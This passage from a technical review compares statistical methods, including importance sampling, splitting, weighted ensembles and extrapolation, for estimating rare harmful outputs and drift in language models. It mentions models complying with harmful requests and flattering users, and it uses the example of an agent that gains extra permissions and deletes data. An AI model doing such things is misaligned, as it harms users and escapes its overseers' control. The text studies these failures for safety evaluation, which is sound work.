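The reference is weak for probabilities near 10⁻⁴, where ten thousand samples give a relative error of 100%. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no harmful replies in the reference samples, which distorts the comparison further. A request with a true probability of 10⁻⁵ has about a 10% chance of producing a harmful reply in 10,000 tries, and if it does, the reference estimate is at least 10⁻⁴. So the comparison can't confirm estimates much below 10⁻⁴. One estimate for Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹², which might be right, or might be too low because the proposal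 missed the most likely harmful replies.

The method also worked for flattering the user and making up facts, two faults that don't involve harmful requests. For each fault, Angell and colleagues tested two of the models on 20 innocent but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain Monte Carlo at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

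### From one request to many

The estimated probability of a harmful reply to one wording of a request is a poor guide to the probability for another wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimates often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated probability was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. Ordinary sampling supported this pattern. For each of 100 requests, they sampled 100 replies from Llama-3.1-8B to the original wording and 100 to the worst rewording. At least one reply was harmful for 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst rewordings.

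What matters in deployment is therefore the spread of probabilities over many requests. Let F(τ) be the share of requests for which the probability of a harmful reply is at most τ. If n new requests come independently from the same source, the chance that at least one exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of requests exceed τ, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 200 new requests will exceed it. Angell and colleagues place this within extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. They estimate F directly from the requests they have evaluated, without fitting any of the theory's curves. Using 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to estimate F, they predicted the worst case among the other 70% well.

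This is a fairly easy test because the rewordings were split at random, so most of the "unseen" requests were presumably new wordings of requests already in the evaluation set. If no evaluated request exceeds τ, the formula predicts that none ever will, however large n is. It can therefore predict how soon users will meet a given level of risk only if that level has already appeared in testing.

### Changing the weights

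For much rarer events, Yang and colleagues train a small set of changes to the model's weights, a method they call Iterative Unalignment. The same weights determine the probabilities at every step, so these changes shift the whole sequence of choices in a coordinated way.

Their analysis divides the error into two parts. Let r be the share of the proposal's texts in which the event happens. Let D measure how far the proposal distorts the proportions among those texts, with D = 0 if it keeps them exactly as they are under the original model. For n samples,

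relative error = √(((1 − r)/r + D/r)/n).

The first part is large if the event is still rare under the proposal, and the second is large if the proposal favours some versions of the event over others. Half of the tilted toy learner's runs were harmful, so the first part is 1. The second is 4.95, so most of the remaining error came from uneven weights among the harmful runs, and making harm even more common would have helped little.

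Yang and colleagues separate the yes-or-no event from a differentiable substitute used for training, which changes smoothly as the weights change. If the event is that a certain word appears, the substitute is the logarithm of the probability that the proposal gives that word, averaged over all positions in the text. This average shows which way to adjust the weights even if the word has never appeared.

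The training objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model, because a proposal trained only on the substitute would end up producing the word in a few unnatural sentences. If the penalty is too small, the proposal concentrates on a few texts and the estimates are far too low, and if it is too large, the event stays rare under the proposal.

Yang and colleagues adjust the penalty during training according to the effective sample size,

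(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size of a hundred weights is 100 if they are all equal and about 1 if one is far larger than the rest combined. The penalty increases when the effective sample size falls below a target.

The effective sample size can be misleading because it is calculated only from the texts the proposal has produced. In the two-sided version of the toy learner, a proposal that almost never goes below −1.2 would typically give no extreme weights, but its estimate would be half the true value. Yang and colleagues warn of this problem and use the effective sample size only to tune the penalty, not as evidence that the estimate is right.

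### Testing estimates down to one in a billion

Checking such estimates requires events whose true probabilities are known. Yang and colleagues mostly chose events in which a given token appears somewhere in a short text. The model computes that token's probability at every position. Adding up these probabilities along an ordinary text, stopping if the token appears, and averaging the sums over many texts gives an unbiased estimate of the event's probability. For an event of probability 4 × 10⁻⁹, about a million texts gave a reference value with a standard error of 0.74%. Counting appearances would have taken nearly five trillion texts to reach the same precision.

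These events are useful for testing importance sampling, even though the reference calculation is a much better way to find their probabilities. Yang and colleagues could withhold that calculation from the estimator, give it only a yes or no for each text, and then compare its estimate with the true probability.

They measure accuracy by the quantile log error, which is the 95th percentile of |log₁₀(estimate/true probability)| over many repeated estimates. A value of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten of the true probability. An estimate of zero has infinite error.

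The more common measure, the average squared relative error, is a poor guide here because it penalizes underestimates lightly, and these are the more dangerous mistake in a safety estimate. An estimate that is far too low has a squared relative error of at most 1, whereas one that is 100 times too high has a squared relative error of 9,801. A method that nearly always underestimates can therefore look excellent until a rare, huge overestimate occurs. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, the token with the worst estimates showed the largest apparent improvement over plain Monte Carlo.

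The tests covered 319 events on two models, GPT-2 Small (about 120 million weights) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), with generated texts of at most 50 tokens. The strongest results are for single tokens on GPT-2 Small. For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, the trained proposal needed about 1,100 samples to reach a quantile log error of 1, while plain Monte Carlo needed 92 million. Including training, that is 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of about 25 days. Across the three text lengths tested, the trained proposal reduced computing time more than 800-fold on average for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷.

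After training, 128 samples gave an average quantile log error of 1.2, or a factor of about 15 in either direction. If the true probability were 10⁻⁸, nearly all estimates would fall between 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. This range is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish 10⁻⁸ from 10⁻⁶.

The savings shrink as the event becomes more complicated. The best saving in computing time was 35-fold for three given words in a fixed order and 11-fold for three words in any order, where the proposal has to cover every possible order. For the more common combinations, training the proposal took more computing time than it saved. Errors were larger on Gemma-2 than on GPT-2 Small, perhaps because Gemma-2's vocabulary is five times as large. Harmful behaviour can presumably take far more forms than three words in any order, and today's models are much larger than Gemma-2, so the 800-fold saving is closer to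 a best case than to what we should expect.

The importance-weighted cross-entropy method did badly in the same setting. When fitted to the same kind of weight changes, it made a token with probability 6 × 10⁻⁴ only 1.6 times as frequent. A simpler version, without importance weights, greatly improved efficiency on some 10-token texts but gave no improvement on 50-token texts.

For a real failure, someone would also have to invent a substitute. Yang and colleagues consider an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes important data. The agent must issue a delete command to do this, so the probability of that command could serve as the substitute. The proposal would then waste samples on delete commands that fail for lack of permission, which is tolerable. A substitute that covers only one of several routes to the failure would be worse, because training would push the proposal away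 from the other routes and the penalty can't bring them back.

### Rewriting texts at random

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, sample rare texts without training any proposal. They give each text a score and multiply its probability by e^(λ × score), which is the exponential tilting of the toy learner with a score for the whole text in place of θ. For the toy learner, we could draw directly from the tilted distribution. A language model offers no way to do that, so Dorman and colleagues use a Markov chain, a sequence of texts in which each is a modified copy of the one before:

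1. Cut the current text at a random point and let the model write a new ending.
2. If the new text has a higher score, keep it.
3. If it has a lower score, keep it with probability e^(−λ × the drop in score), and otherwise go back to the old text.

Over many steps, the chain visits texts in proportion to their tilted probabilities. The original model writes every ending, so its probabilities cancel out of the acceptance rule. The method only requires requesting continuations, so outsiders who can't see a model's weights can use it. Dorman and colleagues run chains at several values of λ and combine them, calculating the importance weights from the overlap between neighbouring values.

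Dorman and colleagues applied this method to TinyStories-8M, a very small model trained on children's stories, to estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. The chains generated about as many tokens as 4.2 million ordinary samples but reached texts orders of magnitude rarer. Many of the least readable texts repeated a syllable dozens of times, and the model gave them a fairly high probability. These texts show how the model fails, which a probability estimate alone wouldn't have shown. The estimates in the far tail are less certain because there was no independent value to compare them with. Some changed by nearly 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so Dorman and colleagues treat them as accurate to within an order of magnitude.

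The method requires a score with many possible values. If the score is only 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, it can't guide the chain from one harmless text toward a harmful one, so Dorman and colleagues recommend a smooth proxy, such as a count of suspicious words. Strongly tilted chains also tend to get stuck on one extreme text. The early words are especially hard to change, because everything after them must be regenerated, and the new text is usually ordinary.

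Yang and colleagues compared this method with their own, Iterative Unalignment, on five single-token events in 10-token texts. They allowed it 38% more computing time and used their own substitute as the score. The chains estimated the probability of the most common event well, at 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ against a true 6.2 × 10⁻⁴. Their estimate for the next most common was about two thirds of the true value of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. The other three events had true probabilities between 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, and the chains never produced those tokens, so the estimates were zero. Iterative Unalignment's estimates were within about 36% of the true values for all five events.

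The developers of the competing method made the comparison, and they used one fixed set of λ values, although Dorman and colleagues say these need adjusting case by case. They also left out improvements that Dorman and colleagues suggest, such as letting strongly and weakly tilted chains exchange texts. The more worrying result is that chains can miss an event entirely and still pass the standard check, which is whether separate chains agree, because chains that have all missed the same event can agree very well.

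### Steering partial texts

Another approach intervenes while the text is being written. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write many texts in parallel and stop at intervals to copy the promising ones and drop others. A "twist function" ψ rates each partial text by its prospects. When a text grows by one token, its weight is multiplied by

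p(token)/q(token) × ψ(new text)/ψ(old text).

The best twist function is the probability that the text will end in the event, given what has been written so far. This is the function h from the ideal proposal, applied to partial texts instead of model states, and here too a rough guess leaves the estimate unbiased. Zhao and colleagues train a neural network to approximate the best twist function. They can also use the network to choose the next token, which combines importance sampling with copying.

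For a yes-or-no event, training the twist function requires examples in which the event happens, and at a probability of 10⁻⁸, finding them is as hard as the original problem. Yang and colleagues tried a version that looked two tokens ahead instead of using a trained function. On ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹, it was slightly less efficient than plain Monte Carlo, because the copies soon descended from only a few partial texts. This result doesn't show that a well-trained twist function would also do poorly. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) also copies partial texts but uses no trained function.

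### What each method needs

| Method | Examples of the failure | Smooth score | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe version by altered activations (Angell and colleagues) | Yes, to build and tune the proposal | No, a yes-or-no judge is enough | Weights and activations |
| Changed weights (Yang and colleagues) | No | Yes, and it must be differentiable | Weights |
| Markov chain of texts (Dorman and colleagues) | No | Yes, on finished texts | Continuations only |
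| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, if the event is yes-or-no | Helpful, but the twist function takes its place | Token probabilities for the full method |

Each method uses other knowledge about the event in place of the missing observations. Angell and colleagues know roughly what harmful compliance looks like inside the model, and Yang and colleagues know which word they are looking for. Neither kind of knowledge is available for a failure that nobody has seen or can describe in advance, and there would be no score to guide a Markov chain.

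Estimates of the probability of realistic harm have been reliably checked only down to about 10⁻⁴, while the estimates checked down to 10⁻⁹ are for the appearance of particular tokens. No one has yet verified an estimate of 10⁻⁶ or below for a harmful behaviour.

### If the model learned from the texts

The safety test that ends each simulated run could use these methods almost unchanged. The approach of Angell and colleagues could make it practical to set the limit on the rate of harmful replies to a given prompt near 10⁻⁴ instead of 1%. But each run would end with a different model, so the proposal distribution might need refitting each time.

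Sampling the run itself is harder. Angell and colleagues sketch an extension to conversations with several turns, in which a simulated user talks to the model and only the model's replies affect the importance weight. They haven't tested the extension, and it doesn't include learning.

A continually learning model changes during the run, so the importance weight of a reply at step t must compare the proposal with the model in its current state Sₜ, which depends on everything earlier in the run. Altered activations or weights that gave a good proposal for S₀ may give a poor one for S₁₀₀. The altered model may write the reply, but the simulation must apply the update to the unaltered model, and if the update rule uses token probabilities, they must be the unaltered model's. Otherwise the simulation follows a different update rule, and importance weights can't correct for that.

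It is also unclear what the proposal should make more common, since harmful replies need not be what causes drift. The agents that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues studied became less safe through harmless tasks alone. A proposal that produced many harmful replies might therefore make the wrong runs more likely. The proposal would need a proxy for whether an experience moves the model towards harm, which is much harder to specify than the probability of a word.

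The runs would also be far longer and take more computation. Yang and colleagues multiplied at most 50 ratios per text. If the model wrote 500 tokens in each of 1,000 conversations, a single run would involve half a million ratios, unless the proposal altered only a few decisive moments, much as Angell and colleagues alter only the opening of a reply. Training one proposal took 38,400 sampled texts. If each were instead an hour-long run, training would take more than four processor-years. A large developer could provide that much computing, but it would be enough only if the number of runs needed didn't grow with their length.

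The Markov chain method would carry over most directly. One would save the model's state at many points, go back to a random one, and simulate a new continuation from there. This requires only a simulator and a score for the final state, not a formula for the distribution of experiences. But the chain would have trouble changing early experiences, just as it has trouble changing early words. In the bandit problem, a few unlucky rewards at the start cause most of the disasters, and the chain would almost never succeed in changing them.

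## Splitting methods that copy runs moving towards harm

Splitting draws every experience from its true distribution, so there are no importance weights to multiply along the experience stream, and we don't need a formula for how likely a user is to write a given message. The simulator only has to save a run partway, reload it and continue it, and can otherwise be a black box. The harmful runs at the end are also roughly a fair sample of the ways harm happens, whereas importance sampling produces a distorted sample that needs reweighting.

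*Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (Budde, Biagi and colleagues, 2019) explains the idea with a coin that lands heads with probability 1/80. The rare event is getting at least three heads in eight flips. If the first flip is heads, the simulation makes seven copies of the sequence and continues each one separately. A copy that reaches three heads counts as 1/7 of an event. If a copy lands a second head on the next flip, the simulation can make five copies of it, each of which counts as 1/35 of an event if it reaches three heads. Most of the flips then go into sequences that are more likely to reach three heads, and the fractions correct for the extra copies.

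### The adaptive algorithm

Milestones are hard to place in advance, because if one is too far from the last, no run reaches it. Adaptive multilevel splitting finds them during the simulation. Cérou, Delyon and colleagues (2018), in *On the Asymptotic Normality of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, analyse a version that replaces one run at a time:

1. Simulate N complete runs and record the highest progress score that each one reaches.
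2. Drop the run whose highest score is the lowest, and make that score the current level.
3. Pick one of the other runs at random and copy it up to the moment when it first passes the current level.
4. Continue the copy from there with fresh random experiences, and record its highest score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until every run has reached harm.

In each round, a share 1 − 1/N of the runs gets past the current level. Multiplying these shares over J rounds gives the estimate

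p ≈ (1 − 1/N)ᴶ.

If 100 runs take 1,600 rounds, for example, the estimate is 0.99¹⁶⁰⁰, or about 1.0 × 10⁻⁷.

The number of rounds is about −N ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. In the ideal case, the variance of the estimate divided by p² is about −ln(p)/N, so

relative error = √(−ln(p)/N).

For the toy learner, −ln p is 16.3, so splitting takes about 1,600 parallel runs and 26,500 partial reruns to reach a relative error of 10%. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 40,000 times as many runs, while 600 were enough with a good proposal distribution. The number of reruns rises slowly as harm gets rarer. At a probability of 10⁻¹⁵, splitting would take about 120,000 reruns and plain Monte Carlo 10¹⁷ runs.

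### What the ideal case assumes

These figures assume that every replacement is a new, independent run, drawn from all the runs that pass the current level. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014), in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case*, point out that the real algorithm instead copies an existing run, so the new run starts from exactly the state its parent was in. This makes no difference if all states with the same score are equally likely to end in harm. One score with that property is h(s), the probability that a model now in state s will end in harm. Researchers who use splitting to study rare chemical changes in molecular simulations call h the committor. It also defined the ideal proposal for importance sampling and, as in that case, anyone who knew h would already know p.

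In the toy learner, θ alone is a poor substitute for h. With one step left, a learner at θ = 1 ends in harm if the last draw exceeds 3, which has a probability of about 1 in 740. With fifty steps left, nearly all of that θ will fade before the end, and the probability of harm is 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, barely higher than at the start. A simulation that ranked runs by their highest θ would fill up with runs that had peaked too early, so a good score has to combine θ with the number of steps left. Even then, the error would be somewhat larger than the formula gives, because the learner moves in jumps and the copies start at different distances beyond the level.

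With an imperfect score, the extra variance depends on how much h differs among runs that have just reached the same level. Cérou and colleagues show that, for large N, the variance is at most twice that of plain Monte Carlo with N runs. Splitting also has to simulate the reruns, about 16 per starting run in the toy learner, so the bound is looser when both methods use the same amount of computation. Importance sampling has no such bound, and its variance can be infinite with a bad proposal. In *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, Rolland and Simonnet (2014) found that results agreed with the theory when the score was ideal but departed significantly from it otherwise.

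*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) proves that the average of the estimate equals p exactly for any score and any number of runs, although the variance still depends on both. The proof covers processes that move in discrete steps, as a model does when it learns by updates.

If several runs tie for the lowest maximum, the algorithm must drop all of them, and copies must start strictly above that level. In one example with a true probability of 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰, a version that dropped only one of the tied runs gave an average estimate of 1.4 × 10⁻¹². Ties would be common with a coarse safety score, such as the number of failed questions out of twenty.

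Splitting methods can also give estimates that are right on average but nearly always too low. Bréhier and colleagues simulated a particle that jitters at random between two valleys connected by two separate passes. They estimated the probability that it crosses to the far valley before falling back into the near one, using 100 parallel runs at a time and repeating the procedure six million times for each of three scores. When the score was distance from the starting valley, the average estimate was 6.2 × 10⁻¹¹, and leaving out the 100 largest estimates lowered it only to 5.6 × 10⁻¹¹. When the score was closeness to the far valley, leaving out the 100 largest lowered the average from 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹.

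A thousand repetitions of the procedure with the second score would most likely have given an estimate several times too low. The confidence interval would probably have been too narrow as well, because it comes from the same unlucky sample. One way to catch this is to compare estimates from several scores. The estimates all have the same expected value, so if their confidence intervals don't overlap, the simulation needs more repetitions.

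### Saving and branching a learning model

To copy a run of a continually learning model, the simulation has to save the whole state, including the weights, the optimiser's running averages, the memory and the simulated users. It then loads this state, changes the random seed and continues the run.

Saved states are small for agents that learn only through memory, because most of what changes is text. They are much larger when the weights change. A model with 8 billion weights and two running averages for each, at four bytes per number, takes 96 GB, so one saved state for each of 1,600 runs takes about 150 TB. Each run needs several saved states, because we don't know in advance which level a copy will have to start from. A run can pass a level for the first time only when its score reaches a new high, so saving the state at those steps is enough.

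The score can also be slow to compute. If it comes from asking a frozen copy of the model a hundred safety questions, testing after every small update could take longer than the update. The copied runs also have to diverge after they branch. If their experiences come from a fixed log of old conversations, every copy will read the same ones and learn nearly the same things. The simulator therefore has to produce new conversations that respond to the model's current behaviour.

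The closest working example is a driving simulation in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024) tested a self-driving system that had to change lanes around an obstacle while its sensors made random errors. They scored each run by how close it had come to breaking a stated traffic rule. They discarded the safest runs, copied others up to the point where they first crossed a threshold score, and simulated onwards from there. They report better estimates from fewer simulations than with plain Monte Carlo or importance sampling.

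Innes and Ramamoorthy argue that importance sampling works better when a single moment causes the failure, whereas driving failures often build up over many dependent steps. Gradual drift would be more like these driving failures. But their driving system didn't learn, and they could use the traffic rule to measure danger at every moment.

### Shared pasts and environments that nobody can copy

Copies of one run share the same history up to the point where they branch, so they are not independent evidence. If all 1,600 final runs descend from a single run at step 40, they include only one version of the first 40 steps. Estimating the error therefore requires repeating the whole procedure independently, because the spread among the final runs is a poor measure of it.

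Copies of a run share its past. This matters little in the toy learner, where early experiences fade, but it could ruin the estimate in the bandit problem, where the first few rewards decide almost everything. Splitting also works best when harm comes through many small steps, and the bandit problem has very few places to make copies. Suppose that three unlucky rewards in a row cause the disaster, each with a probability of about one in a hundred, for a combined probability of one in a million. The simulation can only branch between rewards, so it has to start 3,000 runs for about 30 to get the first unlucky one.

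The environment may be harder to copy than the model. Nobody can return a real user to an earlier state and rerun the conversation, so splitting only works in simulation. Even there, every copy must start with the simulated users and any other agents exactly as they were at the branch, or the probability estimate is no longer guaranteed to be correct on average.

How much this matters depends on the product. Composer trains on many user sessions in each cycle, so drawing new users after a branch is probably a fair approximation. It would be a bad approximation for an assistant that has kept a memory of one person for years, because that person's habits have developed along with the memory.

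### Weighted ensembles on fixed language models

Liu and colleagues have tested a form of splitting on language models, though on fixed ones. Their method, the weighted ensemble, comes from molecular simulation, and it copies partly written texts. It begins with N empty texts, each with a weight of 1/N, and repeats three steps:

1. Let the original model extend every text by some number of tokens.
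2. Sort the texts into groups that seem to have similar prospects of ending in the rare event.
3. Give each group about the same number of places. Fill the places by drawing texts from the group at random, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. Then divide the group's total weight equally among its places.

The method copies texts in groups that have few and removes some from crowded groups. The estimated probability of the event is the total weight of the finished texts in which it happened.

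The estimate is unbiased no matter how the texts are grouped. Suppose a group has a total weight W and n places, and a text in it has weight w. The text fills n × w/W places on average, and each place has a weight of W/n, so the text's copies have a total weight of w on average.

Grouping affects the variance. Liu and colleagues show that a good grouping puts together texts with nearly the same probability of ending in the event, which is h applied to partial texts. Finer groups don't necessarily reduce the variance. If a grouping splits off 1% of the probability without separating texts that are more likely to end in the event from those that are less likely, and both parts get equally many copies, the variance from that stage nearly doubles.

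The main test used TinyStories-33M, a larger relative of the story-writing model that Dorman and colleagues studied. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of each story. For an opening about a girl who finds an old cabinet, the probability of a toxic story was about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. Each estimate used 14,336 samples, and there were 40 repetitions. The most successful versions formed the groups by clustering texts with similar activations (the model's internal representations). From the eighth checkpoint on, they formed the groups by toxicity score instead.

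| Basis for grouping | Average estimate | Estimates of zero | Efficiency (plain Monte Carlo = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, averaged over the text, then toxicity | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% | 2.16 |
| Layer 3 and final layer, latest token, then toxicity | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Layer 3, latest token, then toxicity | 1.19 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| Toxicity throughout | 1.86 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.9% | 0.38 |
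| Random | 2.14 × 10⁻⁵ | 91.2% | 0.18 |

An efficiency of 2 means that plain Monte Carlo would need twice as many samples for the same error. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain Monte Carlo, but grouping by toxicity alone was less efficient, even though 97% of its final samples were toxic. This is probably because a story's first few words show no toxicity yet, so their score doesn't predict which openings will lead to it.

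Even the twofold gain leaves a relative error of about 160% in a single estimate, compared with about 240% for plain Monte Carlo. The table may also make the method look better than it is, because it shows selected settings from the many that Liu and colleagues tried. The close agreement between the averages and the true probability is weak evidence that the method is accurate, because the reference value comes from just 13 toxic stories in about a million and has a relative error of 28%.

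Under the ideal formula, splitting with a perfect score would need about 600 times fewer runs than plain Monte Carlo at this probability. No score could achieve the full reduction for text, because one word can turn a harmless story toxic, but the gap between 600 and 2 suggests that a better score could help a great deal.

Liu and colleagues also estimated how often Llama-3.1-8B complies with harmful requests, using 1,024 samples per estimate. Weighted ensembles came closer to the reference values than two proposal-based methods, including that of Angell and colleagues, but their advantage over plain Monte Carlo was less clear. For a disinformation request with a 2.6% probability of compliance, the weighted-ensemble estimates had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, compared with about 0.50 expected from plain Monte Carlo with the same number of samples. For a request about illegal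 goods, with a probability of 0.25%, the standard deviations were 0.07 and 0.16 percentage points. That looks like a real improvement, but each weighted-ensemble standard deviation was calculated from only five repetitions.

### When the definition of harm changes

A safety team may change its definition of harm after a long simulation. Because weighted ensembles draw every text from the original model, the team can apply the new definition to the old samples, add up the weights again and still get an unbiased estimate.

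Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability for one story opening from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴. The old weighted-ensemble samples gave an estimate of 2.85 × 10⁻⁴ with one of the groupings by internal representations, while those from the two proposal-based methods gave estimates about 60% too low. An ideal proposal for the narrow event would never produce the texts that only the wider definition includes, and a practical one produces too few of them.

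This could be a large advantage for a learning model, because its runs are expensive. A team that kept the final states and their weights could test them years later for a kind of harm that nobody had thought of. But the test by Liu and colleagues was mild, since the new event was a weaker version of the old one. If the new harm were unrelated to the old grouping, the estimate would still be unbiased, but it could easily be less precise than one from plain Monte Carlo.

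### Where a progress score could come from

Splitting can be thousands of times better than plain Monte Carlo or slightly worse, depending almost entirely on the progress score. The ideal score is the probability of eventual harm given the model's present state and the time left, which is easily confused with how harmful the model is now. A model that has stored one bad lesson may still pass every safety test while being much closer to harm than before, just as the opening of a story can lead to toxic text without containing any.

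Budde and colleagues call finding a good score a "highly non-trivial task" that is usually left to an expert. They automated it for industrial equipment using fault trees, which are diagrams of how the failures of single parts combine into a failure of the whole. No comparable diagram exists for how a language model could drift.

The alternative is to learn the score from simulations. *Coupling rare event algorithms with data-based learned committor functions* (2021) combines rare-event methods with an estimate of h learned from data, and *Relative Entropy Methods for the Approximation of Reactive Trajectories* (2025) solves for h while computing the rare paths. Both papers study physical systems. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies splitting to a language model's internal activations instead of its text.

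Weighted ensembles require less, because their groups don't have to be ordered. Someone could cluster the states of a learning model by its answers to a fixed set of questions, without knowing which cluster leads towards harm, and spread the runs evenly over the clusters. The method would then explore unusual kinds of drift as well as common ones, but it would use most of its runs on unusual but harmless changes.

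A predictor trained on models that drift more easily, similar to the approach of Uesato and colleagues, could also serve as the progress score for a safer model. If the predictor were wrong, the estimates would still be right on average, but a typical estimate would probably be too low.

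## Extrapolating from failures common enough to count

Extrapolation estimates the probability of a rare failure without simulating it. Researchers measure how often failures happen under conditions that make them common, look for a pattern, and extend it to the conditions of real use. This requires neither importance weights nor a progress score. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) argues that extrapolation can also be safer, because some forms need only near misses, whereas importance sampling and splitting deliberately produce many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

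The drawback is that the pattern may not continue. If the true curve bends, more measurements make the extrapolated line more precise but don't correct its error, whereas with importance sampling and splitting, more runs eventually bring the estimate to the right answer.

### From a thousand requests to a hundred thousand

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small sample of requests to a large one, for a model that doesn't change. Each request has some probability q of producing a given harmful output, even if it has never done so in testing. The largest q is likely to rise as users send more requests, and Jones and colleagues found that it often does so in a regular way.

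They convert each probability to a score, v = −ln(−ln q), which rises with q. Let S(v) be the share of requests that score above v. Extreme value theory, which Angell and colleagues also draw on, suggests that for high scores ln S(v) is often close to a straight line, av + b, where a is negative. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. The score that one request in n exceeds is then

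v(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The line means that ln q shrinks in size by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that one request in 100 has a q of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a q of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from −6 to −4, so it should be about −2.67 for one request in 10,000 and −1.78 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 requests should therefore cause harm about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 0.01% for the worst of 1,000.

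Jones and colleagues had a model write requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. For most tests, they computed the probability of one particular harmful answer from Claude models released in 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

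The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, so the method is usually fairly accurate but occasionally far off. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing the key fact, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but those probabilities were high enough to measure with a few hundred samples per request.

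In all these tests, the small and large samples came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, with q as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest q was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, it was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

They trace such errors to random noise in the highest scores, curvature in the true line, and rare kinds of request missing from the test set. To study the third cause, they built a game in which a model guards a password and 0.32% of the prompts are optimised attacks. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing no such attack, in which case a curve fitted to the sample cannot show how well the attacks work. A sample of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one.

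Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model until the forecast became accurate, which reduced the squared error in the password game about 60-fold. The forecast might become inaccurate again as a continually learning model changes, so someone would have to keep testing it.

### Undoing a fine-tune

Another approach extrapolates between two versions of a model. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with a model whose developers have fine-tuned it, meaning trained it further on a small set of examples, to make some failure rare. At every token, they compare the probabilities before and after the fine-tune and push the model back the way it came:

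ln P_α(token) = ln P_before(token) + α × [ln P_before(token) − ln P_after(token)] − constant.

The constant makes the probabilities sum to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Values above 0 give models that fail more and more often. When Reichherzer and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the failure rate against α, much of the curve was nearly straight, levelling off only once failures became very common. They could therefore measure the rate where it was high and extend the line to estimate it where it was low.

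An earlier method, logit-path extrapolation, fits this line to measurements at several values of α. Reichherzer and colleagues need measurements at only one value because they can also calculate the line's slope there. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing outputs, so the slope of its logarithm is the average slope of the log-probability over failing outputs. Calculating those slopes requires only the two models' token probabilities.

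They tested this on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with 41 failure rates for insecure code. With 1,024 labelled outputs per measurement, 37 of the 41 estimates were within a factor of three of a direct count, at rates down to a few in 100,000. On the failures where they could compare both methods using equal numbers of labels, the typical error was a factor of 1.35, compared with 2.11 for a line through four points.

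The straight line has been observed, but the method doesn't guarantee it. The formula makes the log-odds between any two tokens change linearly with α, but the failure rate of whole outputs can curve. If the second derivative of the log failure rate never exceeds C, extending the line over a distance Δ can shift the log of the estimate by up to CΔ²/2. We can't tell how large C is along the rest of the path from the measurement at one end. The starting point also affects accuracy. When Reichherzer and colleagues moved it one unit of α higher, closer to where the curve levels off, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

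The estimate can be far off when the rare failures differ from the common ones, as in one of their coding tasks. After fine-tuning, every failure in the direct counts was a program that loaded a file safely but didn't catch one type of error, a mistake that the pushed-back model seldom made. The estimate was 14% below the direct count for one version of the fine-tuned model, but eight times too low for the version one training step later, which had nearly the same true rate. The first result was probably partly luck, although both direct counts are rough, with only five and eight failures. Importance sampling on the same outputs did worse, with estimates 11 times too high and 24 times too low.

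The models before and after a fine-tune resemble two successive states of a continually learning model, so this is the existing test closest to a real update. But it estimates how often a model in a known state fails, not the probability of harmful drift.

### Forecasting from the training data

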